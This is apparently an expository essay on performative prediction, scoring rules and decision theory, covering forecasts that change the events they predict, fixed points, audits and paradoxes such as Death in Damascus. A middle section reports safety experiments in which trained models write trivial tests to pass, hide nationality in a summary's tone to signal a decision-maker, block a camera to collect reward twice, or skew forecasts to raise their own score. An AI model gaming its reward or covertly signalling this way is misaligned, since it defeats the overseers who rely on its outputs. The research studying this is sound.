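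Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent that evaluates whole policies. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent calculates the expected reward for a range of probabilities of one-boxing and picks the best. It consistently took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was lower, which is the optimal policy. It also found the optimal policies in Death in Damascus and similar problems. But they gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that comparing whole policies gives the optimal answer in a known environment, but not that a learner could discover this answer from experience.

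Stable and optimal policies can also differ in longer tasks, where the environment changes in response to the policy in use. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example in which always taking one action is stable, but taking another action a quarter of the time earns more.

### Selecting models by their long-run score

A model can be myopic in every training step and still come to steer outcomes if its developers choose among several versions by how well they score in use. Suppose the crowdfunding company is deciding how cautious to make its forecasts. In each round of retraining, the site multiplies the latest success rate by a constant c and publishes the result. The company tries three values of c on separate copies of the site and waits for the forecasts on each copy to settle.

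| Value of c | Forecast it settles on | Score in use | Score on old records with 40% successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.573 | 0.378 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If the company picks the copy that scored best in use, it chooses c = 0, and the site announces that every campaign will fail. The comparison among copies gave credit for discouraging backers, although no retraining step did. If the company instead tests the three forecasts on the same old records, it chooses c = 1 and publishes accurate forecasts.

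Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive hidden if a learner could score better by changing its own data but its training method would not lead it to do so. Their experiments tested whether an outer loop, a procedure that compares and adjusts learners while they train, would reveal such incentives. They mainly used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the step size.

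In one experiment, the learner predicts two random numbers in each round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average 0, so predicting 0 for each minimizes the expected error in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is certain to be 0 in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected error in the current round but lets the learner predict the first number without error in the next. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this, whereas population-based training often did, especially with large populations.

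The other experiment is a prisoner's dilemma against the learner's own previous action. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The learners' training objective was to maximise only the current reward, so they should have defected. They defected under ordinary training but often cooperated under population-based training.

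A longer time horizon explains only part of this result. If the outer loop compares learners over several rounds, cooperators have time to benefit from their earlier cooperation. But learners also cooperated when the outer loop compared them after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner inclined to cooperate now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so tends to be in a better situation. The selection procedure then favours cooperation because it is a sign of a good situation, even though cooperating lowers the current reward. Evidential theory recommends one-boxing by the same reasoning.

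To test this explanation, they removed the outer loop and trained a simple value learner that tried a random action 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating in about 80 to 90% of rounds. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that usually repeats its last action mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Its Q-values for the two actions therefore stayed close together. This doesn't contradict Bell and colleagues' theorem, which covers learners that eventually stop taking inferior actions and whose estimates become accurate once their policies settle.

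Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. They moved the learners among several copies of the environment, so that the benefits of one learner's cooperation went to another. This brought unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in both experiments, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and people who dislike what they see use the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers built the users' responses into the simulation, so it cannot show how large the effect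 would be on a real news site, but it does show that selection can strengthen such an effect even if developers don't change how they measure performance.

Selection need not be a deliberate part of training. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists economic competition as another possible source of steering. If customers prefer the forecasting service with the best record, services that make events easier to predict can drive out more honest ones. A model might also learn to search for high-scoring predictions by itself.

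### Tests of short-horizon training

Recent experiments with language models suggest that the training objective affects how far ahead a system plans. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, gave models a task in which they could pay to consult various tools before guessing a hidden answer. They then compared each model's choices with those of known strategies, in situations where the strategies would choose differently. Rewarding individual steps produced behaviour closest to a myopic strategy, while rewarding the final outcome produced behaviour closest to full planning. The models could not change the hidden answer, so the experiment tests how they plan, not whether they would influence the answer if they could.

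In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind team (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested myopic training as a safety measure. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The method aims to prevent a system from gaining reward through a multi-step plan that its overseers do not understand.

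In one test, a language model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. The model trained with MONA received lower rewards, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. In another test, a model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan using only that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, so that similar facts sounded worse for some applicants. The model trained with MONA did not do this.

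The protection depends on where the overseer's approval comes from. In a further version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had an unchanging copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model soon learned to signal nationality to this copy. Its reward again depended on what its action caused, so training favoured summaries that influenced the decision.

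In a third test, a simulated agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the team's published data that agents cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never with MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples to recognise good behaviour. The best of these agents never cheated either, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the published MONA results. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so they may have avoided cheating only because they had learned very little.

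Shortening the horizon does not stop a forecaster from influencing its own score. Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA cannot prevent a system from exploiting its reward within a single step, and a public forecast can influence its score in one step. If a crowdfunding site trained its forecaster with policy gradients on one campaign at a time, the horizon would be as short as possible, but the forecasts would still drift towards 0. The engineers could remove this incentive by having an overseer judge each forecast before the campaign ends, or by treating the recorded outcome as a constant when they compute the gradient of the score.

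## How far a score-maximising predictor departs from honest forecasts

It takes some care to avoid rewarding a forecaster for its influence. If engineers simply train for the best realised score, an inaccurate forecast can win. Suppose an analyst forecasts whether a new payment system will catch on. Shops install it only if they expect other shops to, so a forecast of p makes the chance of success 0.024 + 0.97p if p is at most 0.8, and 0.8 if p is higher. The only accurate forecast is 0.8, which has a quadratic score of 0.68. Retraining leads to it slowly. A forecast of 0 lowers the chance of success to 2.4% and scores 0.952, the highest score available.

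The forecast of 0 is wrong by only 2.4 percentage points, but it is 80 points away from the accurate forecast, and it makes a system that would probably have succeeded almost certain to fail. A forecast's error, |p − f(p)|, can therefore be small when its distance from the fixed point, |p − p*|, is large. Oesterheld and colleagues study both quantities and use responses shaped like this one to prove that the distance can be arbitrarily close to 1, even if f has only one fixed point and its slope is always below 1.

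### A knife-edge condition

Unless the best-scoring forecast is 0 or 1, a small change to it in either direction must bring no gain. The full gradient of the score is then zero:

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p) = 0.

At a fixed point the first term vanishes, so the second must too. Either g(p) = 0, so the forecaster scores the same whether or not the event happens, or f′(p) = 0, so small changes in the forecast have no effect on the event. Under the quadratic score, g is zero only at 0.5. An accurate forecast of 0.6 can therefore be optimal only if the response curve is flat at 0.6.

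Oesterheld and colleagues consider a smooth response function drawn at random from a distribution that gives no single value or slope a positive probability. They show that, with probability one, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both accurate and optimal. The assumption about the distribution excludes events that forecasts cannot affect, such as rain. The theorem does not establish how inaccurate the optimal forecast is.

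A forecaster who has announced a high probability has an incentive like that of a trader who already holds many contracts that pay out if the event happens. If buying one more contract makes the event more likely, the trader will pay slightly too much for it, because the purchase raises the value of all the others.

Dishonest forecasts can score best even in a world that dampens forecasts, where moving the forecast by ten points always moves the true probability by less than ten. For every strictly proper score and every fixed point p* strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a dampening world in which p* is the only fixed point and some other forecast scores better. They start from a world in which every forecast comes true exactly. Some forecast p′ then scores more than p*, because the score for accurate forecasts is a strictly convex function. They then shift the true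 probability slightly from the forecast towards p*. This makes p′ slightly inaccurate, but if the shift is small enough, p′ still scores more than p*.

### The size of the error

Rearranging the condition gives the error of an optimal forecast between 0 and 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The slope f′(p) measures the forecaster's influence. The numerator g(p) is its stake in the event. The denominator g′(p) measures how steeply the score punishes inaccuracy, since a small error e costs about ½g′(p)e². If the slope of f is never steeper than L, the error is therefore at most

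L × |g(p)|/g′(p),

and this bound also holds for optimal forecasts of 0 and 1. If L is below 1, dividing the bound by 1 − L gives a limit on the distance from the fixed point. In the payment example 1 − L is only 0.03, so that limit is useless.

For the quadratic score, |g(p)|/g′(p) is |p − 0.5|. If L is at most 0.1, a forecast of 0.9 is within four percentage points of the true probability. The table shows the optimal forecast for straight-line responses with a fixed point at 0.6.

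| Slope of f | Best-scoring forecast | True chance | Error | Distance from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.613 | 0.038 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

When the slope exceeds 0.5, the forecaster always does best by announcing certainty. The error then shrinks as the slope rises, but only because the forecast pulls the true probability closer to it. Oesterheld and colleagues found the same pattern numerically for both the quadratic and the logarithmic score. For any slope up to 0.5, the error reaches the bound at some position of the fixed point.

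The logarithmic score, on which developers train language models, has a bound of about 0.22L, less than half the quadratic score's 0.5L. It also never rewards a claim of certainty about an uncertain event. Suppose the chance of an accident is 0.015 + 0.25p, so the accurate forecast is 2%. Under the quadratic score, the highest-scoring forecast is 0, which makes the true chance 1.5%. Under the logarithmic score, it is about 0.8%, which makes the true chance 1.7%. The logarithmic forecast is off by less than one percentage point, but anyone who relied on it to buy insurance would underestimate the risk by about half.

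### Designing a better score

Designers can lower the bound by choosing a score that makes |g(p)|/g′(p) small everywhere. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential score. If g(p) = e^(Kp), then g′(p) = Ke^(Kp), so the ratio is 1/K at every forecast and the error is at most L/K. Designers who know L can make the error as small as they like by raising K.

The drawback is that mistakes are penalised far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. To keep the error below one percentage point when L is 0.5, K has to be 50. The same misreport is then penalised e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as heavily when the true probability is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. Nobody could pay a human forecaster on this scale, and an AI system trained on it might learn almost nothing about unlikely events.

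Other scores do not avoid the problem. To keep |g|/g′ small, the stake g must grow quickly relative to its own size, which means exponentially. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any proper score guaranteeing a small error has stakes that vary exponentially, both in L and in one divided by the permitted error. If L is 0.5 and the permitted error is a tenth of a percentage point, their formula implies that some misreport between 0.25 and 0.75 is penalised over 600 million times as heavily as an equal misreport elsewhere in that range.

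With three or more outcomes, even extreme stakes are not enough to keep forecasts close to honest. A forecast for three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and contour lines join the points where an accurate forecast gets the same score. The proof takes a nearly straight stretch of contour and constructs a response in which moving the announcement along it moves the true probabilities towards higher scores. The part of the resulting error that lies along the contour barely lowers the forecaster's score, because the score hardly changes in that direction, while the part that points towards higher scores raises it. With two outcomes there is no direction along which the score stays nearly constant, so the forecaster cannot misreport in one direction to shift the probabilities in another.

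The result rules out a guarantee of arbitrarily small error for a given L. For weak influence, however, the minimum error it establishes is only about 0.013L, while the quadratic score guarantees an error of at most about 0.82L, both measured as straight-line distances in the triangle. A much better score than the quadratic one might therefore still exist for three outcomes.

### Simulated responses

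To see how large errors might typically be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the quadratic score. For each outcome, they randomly drew the five probabilities that would result if the forecaster announced that outcome as certain. For any other forecast, the resulting probabilities were the average of these sets, weighted by the forecast's probabilities, so f was linear. They generated 1,000 such worlds and searched each for the best-scoring forecast, abandoning 52 searches that took more than two minutes.

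In the 948 completed runs, the mean error was 0.100 and the mean distance from the fixed point was 0.152. These are straight-line distances, so overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives an error of about 0.1. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. Errors tended to be larger where the response was more sensitive (correlation 0.31) and where the fixed point was further from equal probabilities (correlation 0.41).

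The bound based on sensitivity alone was much too high, exceeding the actual error by 0.404 on average. A bound that also uses the forecast's distance from equal probabilities exceeded the error by only 0.064, but calculating this bound requires knowing the forecast first.

These simulations show that substantial errors can arise without a specially constructed response. They cannot show how large errors would be in practice, because that depends on how strongly real people respond. The published averages imply a mean sensitivity of about 0.56, so the simulated public was very responsive. For a yes/no event with a sensitivity of 0.05, the quadratic score's bound limits the error to 2.5 percentage points. The simulated responses were also linear, which excludes jumps and, except in degenerate cases, multiple fixed points. The simulated forecaster knew f exactly and found the highest-scoring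 forecast, whereas a trained model might do neither.

### Accurate forecasts at the extremes

Even if engineers could restrict a score maximiser to accurate forecasts, it would still choose the one with the highest expected score. An accurate forecast p has expected score G(p), and G is strictly convex for every strictly proper score, so its graph lies below the straight line between any two of its points. If there are three fixed points, at least one of the outer two therefore scores higher than the middle one. In the bank-run example, no strictly proper score can make 0.6 the highest-scoring of the three accurate forecasts.

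The forecaster would be indifferent between fixed points only if G took the same value at all of them. With two outcomes, a strictly convex G can take the same value at no more than two points, and designers who do not know f do not know which points to equalise. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with more than two outcomes, a fixed point that is a weighted average of others always scores less than at least one of them.

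If the score treats the two outcomes alike, the forecaster prefers whichever fixed point is closer to certainty. Designers can change this preference by adding a bonus that depends only on the outcome. Under the quadratic score, accurate forecasts of a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of a run both have an expected score of 0.82. A bonus of 0.1 whenever there is no run raises the first to 0.91 but the second only to 0.83, so the forecaster now prefers the fixed point where the bank is safer. The bonus would not affect the forecaster's honesty about events it cannot influence. But it does steer the forecaster towards a particular outcome, so the designers have to choose that outcome well.

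A predictor can therefore make small errors and still have harmful incentives. The exponential score favours the highest fixed point, because its stake in the event is always positive. With K = 125, the newspaper's AI would announce about 0.913 when the chance of a run was 0.908, so its forecast would be almost perfectly honest, but the bank would probably fail. Retraining can also end at 0.9, but only because of where it starts.

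### Audits

One could instead punish forecasters directly for lying. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit to the usual score. Let p₀ be the chance of the event before anyone makes a forecast. In Chan's "drift" model, the forecast pulls this chance part of the way towards itself, so f(p) = p₀ + s(p − p₀). The expected penalty from the audit grows with the distance between the forecast and p₀; take it to be (A/2)(p − p₀)². If the score is the squared error with its sign reversed, and A is greater than 4s − 2, the best forecast is

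p = p₀ + s(2p₀ − 1)/(A + 2 − 4s),

or the nearest endpoint if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. With p₀ = 0.75 and s = 0.2, the forecaster announces 0.833 without an audit, 0.795 if A is 1, and 0.759 if A is 10. No finite penalty brings the forecast all the way to 0.75. Near the honest report the penalty grows with the square of the lie, while the gain is proportional to the lie, so a small enough lie always pays. Chan proves this for every strictly proper score that treats the two outcomes alike, except when p₀ is 0, 0.5 or 1.

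Chan's "reversion" model covers elections in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. The closer the forecast is to 0 or 1, the more it pulls the true chance towards 0.5. In the numerical results, forecasters exaggerate the favourite's chances under drift but understate them under reversion, because f′(p) in the error formula changes sign. The best choice among the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical (another strictly proper rule) scores also depends on the model, and under drift it depends on p₀ as well.

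Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and keeping the audit, so that the forecaster cares only about reporting p₀. This requires an auditor who can tell what p₀ was, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how to impose such a cost on an algorithm. Under reversion, announcing p₀ also tends to mislead voters, because p₀ is usually not a fixed point. If the favourite's original chance is 0.9, announcing 0.9 lowers it to 0.644. The fixed point is about 0.78, and a forecaster who maximised the quadratic score without an audit would announce about 0.70, making the true chance 0.83. The audited forecaster reports the original probability faithfully but is off by 26 points, twice the score maximiser's error.

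### Scoring only the error

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, start from the fact that the expected squared error has two parts:

(f(p) − p)² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The expected loss is the sum of the forecast's inaccuracy and the uncertainty that would remain even if the forecast were accurate. A forecaster who can influence the event gains by reducing this uncertainty, which favours more extreme forecasts. On the crowdfunding site, a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, which is lower than the accurate forecast's loss of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 at 0.4.

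Boeken and colleagues propose penalising only the first part. Nobody knows f(p), but one can estimate the penalty without bias from two or more independent outcomes under the same forecast. With two outcomes, z₁ and z₂, each 1 for success or 0 for failure, their estimate reduces to

(z₁ − p)(z₂ − p).

Suppose the site publishes 0.4 for two similar campaigns. The penalty is 0.36 if both succeed, 0.16 if both fail, and −0.24 if only one succeeds, which averages to zero when the true chance is 0.4. If the site publishes 0 for both, the penalty is 1 when both succeed and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.04. The accurate forecast now has the lower average penalty, without exponential stakes. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility results, which concern scores that depend on a single outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove a further impossibility result for ordinary scores applied to conditional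 forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* addresses this obstacle through competition between forecasters.

The method also removes the preference for extreme fixed points, because every accurate forecast has an expected penalty of zero. For the newspaper's AI, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all have the same expected penalty. But the estimate needs at least two outcomes that are independent once the forecast is published, and a referendum or a run on a particular bank happens only once.

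## Cases with no ratifiable option

Some choices have no ratifiable option, and some events have no accurate forecast. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) adapted the best-known choice of this kind, *Death in Damascus*, from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, because he knows their appointment is in Aleppo, and tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day.

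In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book names the city where they will be. The man knows this and knows that nothing he does now can change the entry. In the table, dying has a value of −100, surviving has a value of 0, and the predictions are, for simplicity, certain to be right.

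| | Value of staying in Damascus | Value of going to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing a decision to stay | −100 | 0 |
| Supposing a decision to go | 0 | −100 |

In each row, the other city is better than the one he has decided on, so neither option is ratifiable. Under evidential theory, the two cities tie at −100. A causal theorist who insists on ratifiability can recommend neither city.

Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 paper contains a forecasting problem with the same structure, and Farina and Perdomo discuss it again. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the school with the cut-off helps pupils whose published chance of graduating is 0.5 or less, and that pupils always graduate with help and never graduate without it. Only a forecast of 0 or 1 could then be accurate. But a pupil with a forecast of 0 gets help and graduates, and a pupil with a forecast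 of 1 gets no help and does not graduate. If the school starts at 0 and retrains on the latest results, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

The fixed-point argument of the 1950s does not apply, because the response function jumps over the diagonal at 0.5. Every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Unlike the man in Damascus, the school can hedge. A forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, the lowest available, so it is performatively optimal. But it is not stable, because pupils with that forecast all graduate, and retraining on their results would produce a forecast of 1.

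### Tossing a coin

Harper says the man should choose at random. He assumes that Death can predict that the man will toss a coin but not how it will land. A fair coin then gives the man an even chance of survival wherever Death goes, for an expected value of −50. A biased coin is worse. If the man stays in Damascus with probability 0.6, he should expect Death there, and his expected value falls to −60.

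The coin remains the best choice if the man has a small reason to prefer one city. Suppose his mother lives in Damascus and a last visit is worth 5. Evidential theory now recommends staying, which is worth −95, over going, which is worth −100. Staying is still unratifiable, because once he has decided to stay, he would do better in Aleppo. Flipping the coin guarantees him an average of −47.5 whichever city Death visits.

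In another of Harper's cases, which comes from the philosopher Reed Richter, randomising is better than picking either option outright. Two partners who think alike must each pick option A or option B. Each gets 10 if both pick A, 100 if they pick differently, and −1,000 if both pick B. Richter thought that a sensible person would pick A and that causal theory could not support that choice, because someone who expects her partner to pick A would gain by switching to B. But if both partners pick A with probability 0.9244, each has an expected payoff of 16.8, and neither would gain by changing her own probabilities.

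Harper's solution to *Death in Damascus* works only if Death is equally likely to go to either city when the man tosses a fair coin. Suppose instead that Death always goes to Aleppo in that case. A man who has decided to toss the coin should then expect Death in Aleppo, so he would be better off staying in Damascus. The coin is therefore no longer ratifiable, and neither is any other mixture. His best probability of staying is 1 if he has decided to stay with a probability of at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise, which is the same response function as the school's.

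### Murder Lesion

Sometimes flipping a coin would not help even if nobody could predict the result. The philosopher Andy Egan devised an example called Murder Lesion as an objection to causal decision theory. In it, a woman has a gun aimed at a tyrant. Killing him would be worth 10, shooting and missing −10, and not shooting 0. Some people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. People without the lesion always hit.

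In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) supposes that 30% of people have the lesion, and that 70% of those with it and 10% of those without it shoot. Before the woman deliberates, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it looks better than refraining. But 28% of people shoot, and 21% both shoot and have the lesion, so 75% of those who shoot have it, compared with 12.5% of those who refrain.

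| | Chance of the lesion | Value of shooting | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing a decision to shoot | 0.75 | −5 | 0 |
| Supposing a decision to refrain | 0.125 | 7.5 | 0 |

Neither option is ratifiable. If the woman chooses by rolling a die, the result gives her no evidence about her brain, so the chance of the lesion stays at 0.3. Shooting is still worth 4, and she would do better to shoot than to follow the roll, so no mixture of the options is ratifiable either. Joyce adds that someone might penalise her for randomising, and that she could ignore the die after rolling it.

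### Deliberation that ends in divided belief

Joyce's solution uses a model of deliberation from Skyrms. An agent begins with probabilities for her own acts. She calculates the expected utility of each act, then averages these utilities, weighted by her probabilities. She raises the probability of acts that beat the average and lowers the probability of those below it. Her new probabilities are evidence about the world, so she recalculates the expected utilities and repeats the process until her probabilities stop changing.

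Suppose the man in Damascus thinks he will stay with probability 0.6, and that survival is now worth 10 and death 0. He should think it 60% likely that Death will be in Damascus, so staying is worth 4, going is worth 6, and the weighted average is 4.8. In one simple version of the model, he revises the probability of each act by multiplying it by the act's expected utility and dividing by the average. His probability of staying becomes 0.6 × 4/4.8 = 0.5. The two cities then look equally good, so he has no reason to revise his probabilities again.

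In Murder Lesion, let s be the woman's probability that she will shoot. Her probability of having the lesion is 0.75s + 0.125(1 − s), and the value of shooting works out at

7.5 − 12.5s.

At the initial 0.28 this is 4, so she becomes more inclined to shoot. But as s rises, she has more reason to think she has the lesion, and the value of shooting falls. It reaches zero at s = 0.6 and is negative above that. Deliberation therefore ends with a 0.6 probability of shooting and a 0.5 probability of the lesion.

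This calculation keeps fixed what each act would reveal about the lesion. Joyce also considers keeping fixed how the lesion affects behaviour, so that 70% of people with it shoot and 10% of people without it do, however the woman feels about shooting. If the probability of the lesion is 0.5, the probability of shooting is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. He leans towards this approach but has no principled argument against the other. The balance also depends on the stakes. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, uses a version of the case where missing has a utility of −30, 20% of people have the lesion, and 80% of those shoot. The method that gave 0.6 puts the balance there at about 0.32.

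Egan took causal decision theory to recommend shooting at once, because shooting has the higher expected utility at the start. Joyce replies that the woman should first take into account that she currently favours shooting, since this is relevant and she can learn it without penalty. Similarly, a blackjack player who can look at her face-down card without penalty should look before deciding whether to take another.

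It is harder to say what she should do once her beliefs balance. Joyce holds that she may pick either act, since both are worth 0. She will regret whichever she picks, but he does not count this against her choice, because she would have regretted any alternative too.

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, thinks a rational person should not come to regret a decision merely by learning that they have made it. He therefore treats a mixed decision as a state of belief, in which a person ends deliberation with certain probabilities for their own acts. Decision theory then evaluates these probabilities instead of acts, which he calls odd. He accepts this because few people have a randomising device in their heads, and because giving someone an actual device would add new options and so change the problem.

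In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many of these cases this proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account. Neither account gives the woman a reason to pull the trigger or to put the gun down.

### When uncertainty is punished

In these solutions, the value of a state of indecision is the average value of the acts it might lead to. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, objects that indecision can itself do harm. Suppose Death can foresee how the man will resolve his indecision, including how any coin will land. The man is then sure to die if he remains undecided. But he does not know where Death is waiting, so choosing either city outright seems to offer a 50% chance of survival. Indecision is then worse than either act, so its value is not their average.

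Schwarz supposes that Death is always right about people who dither but right only 60% of the time about people who make a firm choice. A firm choice of either city gives the man a 40% chance of survival, compared with none if he dithers. Whichever city he picks, he will think that the other would have given him a 60% chance. The problem remains if indecision is treated as a state of belief. If Death's sister will kill him for being unsure what he will do, he should make up his mind, even though neither choice is ratifiable.

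A reader of Schwarz's essay replied that an equilibrium still exists if indecision is listed as a third option that is certain to end in death. In this equilibrium, the man gives indecision no probability and divides his belief equally between the two cities. But dividing his belief equally is the same as being undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. The reader concluded that indecision should not count as an option. Schwarz agrees, but maintains that a theory that recommends ending up undecided has to take into account the harm of being undecided.

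The man might face a dilemma in which every choice is irrational. Schwarz also considers that decision theory might make no recommendation here, that it might be indeterminate what rationality permits, or that a backup rule might select among the unratifiable options. He is unsure which is right, though he is tempted to say that the man should make a firm choice and take his 40% chance. Harper calls cases where nothing is ratifiable, even with mixtures allowed, "genuinely pathological" and does not mind that causal decision theory makes no recommendation in them.

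An engineer who has to deploy a model still needs a way to choose one when no option is ratifiable. For predictors, at least, a form of randomising works under much weaker assumptions than Harper's.

### Learning without regret

Farina and Perdomo's theorem about stable mixtures covers any no-regret learner. In round t, the learner deploys a model θₜ, and a data point zₜ results. The learner's regret after T rounds is the total loss of its models on these data minus the total loss of the best single model. A learner has "no regret" if its regret per round tends to zero or below, whatever the data. Gradient descent with shrinking steps achieves this for convex losses, whose graphs never bend downwards. Retraining on all past data also achieves it if the loss is strongly convex.

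The mixture gives each of the T models the same probability, and people respond to whichever one the developer draws. The theorem states that, on average over the data seen during training, no single model would beat the mixture on the data the mixture causes by more than the regret per round.

To see why, take any rival model φ. In each round, one can compare θₜ with φ in two ways:

- the actual difference between their losses, on the data point zₜ that appeared;
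- the expected difference, averaged over all the data points that θₜ might have caused.

The rival's advantage over the mixture is the average of the expected differences. The no-regret property limits only the average of the actual differences, so we must also show that the two averages agree in expectation. The learner chooses θₜ before zₜ appears, so given the history up to that point, the actual difference equals the expected one on average. The running total of the gaps between them is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's total winnings from a series of fair bets, and its expected value is zero.

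The proof doesn't restrict how the data depend on the model, because a no-regret guarantee holds even in the worst case, where an opponent sees each model before choosing the data. Farina and Perdomo also show that if losses are bounded and vary smoothly enough with the model, the mixture is very likely to be nearly stable after a single long run. The same argument applies to several developers whose models affect one another's data, such as the makers of competing navigation apps.

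### A stable mixture of wrong forecasts

The school can apply this result by retraining on all its past records instead of only the latest. Under squared error, the best fit is the average of all outcomes so far. If the school's first forecast is 0, the first pupil graduates and the average is 1. The second pupil therefore gets a forecast of 1 and fails, which lowers the average to 1/2.

| Round | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
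|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 4/7 | 0 | 0.327 |

The pattern continues. After an even number of rounds, half of the outcomes are 1, so the next forecast is exactly 1/2 and the pupil graduates. This puts the average slightly above 1/2, so the following pupil gets no help and fails. (The formula that Farina and Perdomo print for this sequence has the forecasts approaching 1/2 from below, but direct calculation shows that they approach it from above.)

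Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the school picks at random among its 1,000 forecasts. Half of the pupils will graduate, so the best single forecast for the pooled results is 1/2, with an average squared error of 0.25. The mixture's average squared error is about 0.253. The general bound on the gap between the two errors is (1 + ln T)/T for this method, or about 0.008 after T = 1,000 rounds. As the rounds continue, the gap shrinks toward zero, and the school has no reason to replace its mixture with any single forecast.

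Yet the mixture is right only on average. Each forecast is off by about 50 percentage points for the pupil who receives it, because pupils with a forecast of 1/2 always graduate and those with a forecast slightly above 1/2 always fail. Anyone who knew the response function and saw the exact forecast could predict the result with certainty. The forecaster in Perdomo's earlier example is also right only on average, but alternates between two numbers that are each only slightly wrong.

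Randomising alone would not have produced a stable mixture. If the school picked at random between 0 and 1, the forecasts it alternated between at first, its average squared error would be 1. Always publishing 1/2 would reduce the error to 0.25 on the same results.

The man in Damascus cannot use this method if Death foresees his coin toss. Suppose he stays with probability x. He always dies, because the book names Damascus with probability x and Aleppo with probability 1 − x, matching his choice each time. If the book's entries were held fixed, he would survive with probability 1 − x by always staying and with probability x by always going. One of these is at least 0.5, so no mixture is stable. The theorem does not apply because a learner restricted to two cities cannot avoid regret against an opponent who foresees every move. The school avoids this problem because it can publish intermediate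 numbers, while the man must choose one of the two cities. A forecast of 1/2 gives the school a loss of only 0.25, whatever the pupil's result.

### A regret that requires accuracy

Treutlein and Hudson use a stricter definition of regret, under which a learner must be accurate to have no regret. They compare the learner with an expert who sees each forecast pₜ and knows the probability f(pₜ) that results from it, but does not know the outcome. The expert scores best by announcing f(pₜ) every time. A learner has no regret in this sense if the gap between its average score and the expert's shrinks to zero.

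The comparison is fair because the expert is not told the outcome. If the chance of rain is always 0.7, an expert who knew the outcomes would forecast a 100% chance of rain on every wet day and 0% on every other day, which no honest forecaster could match.

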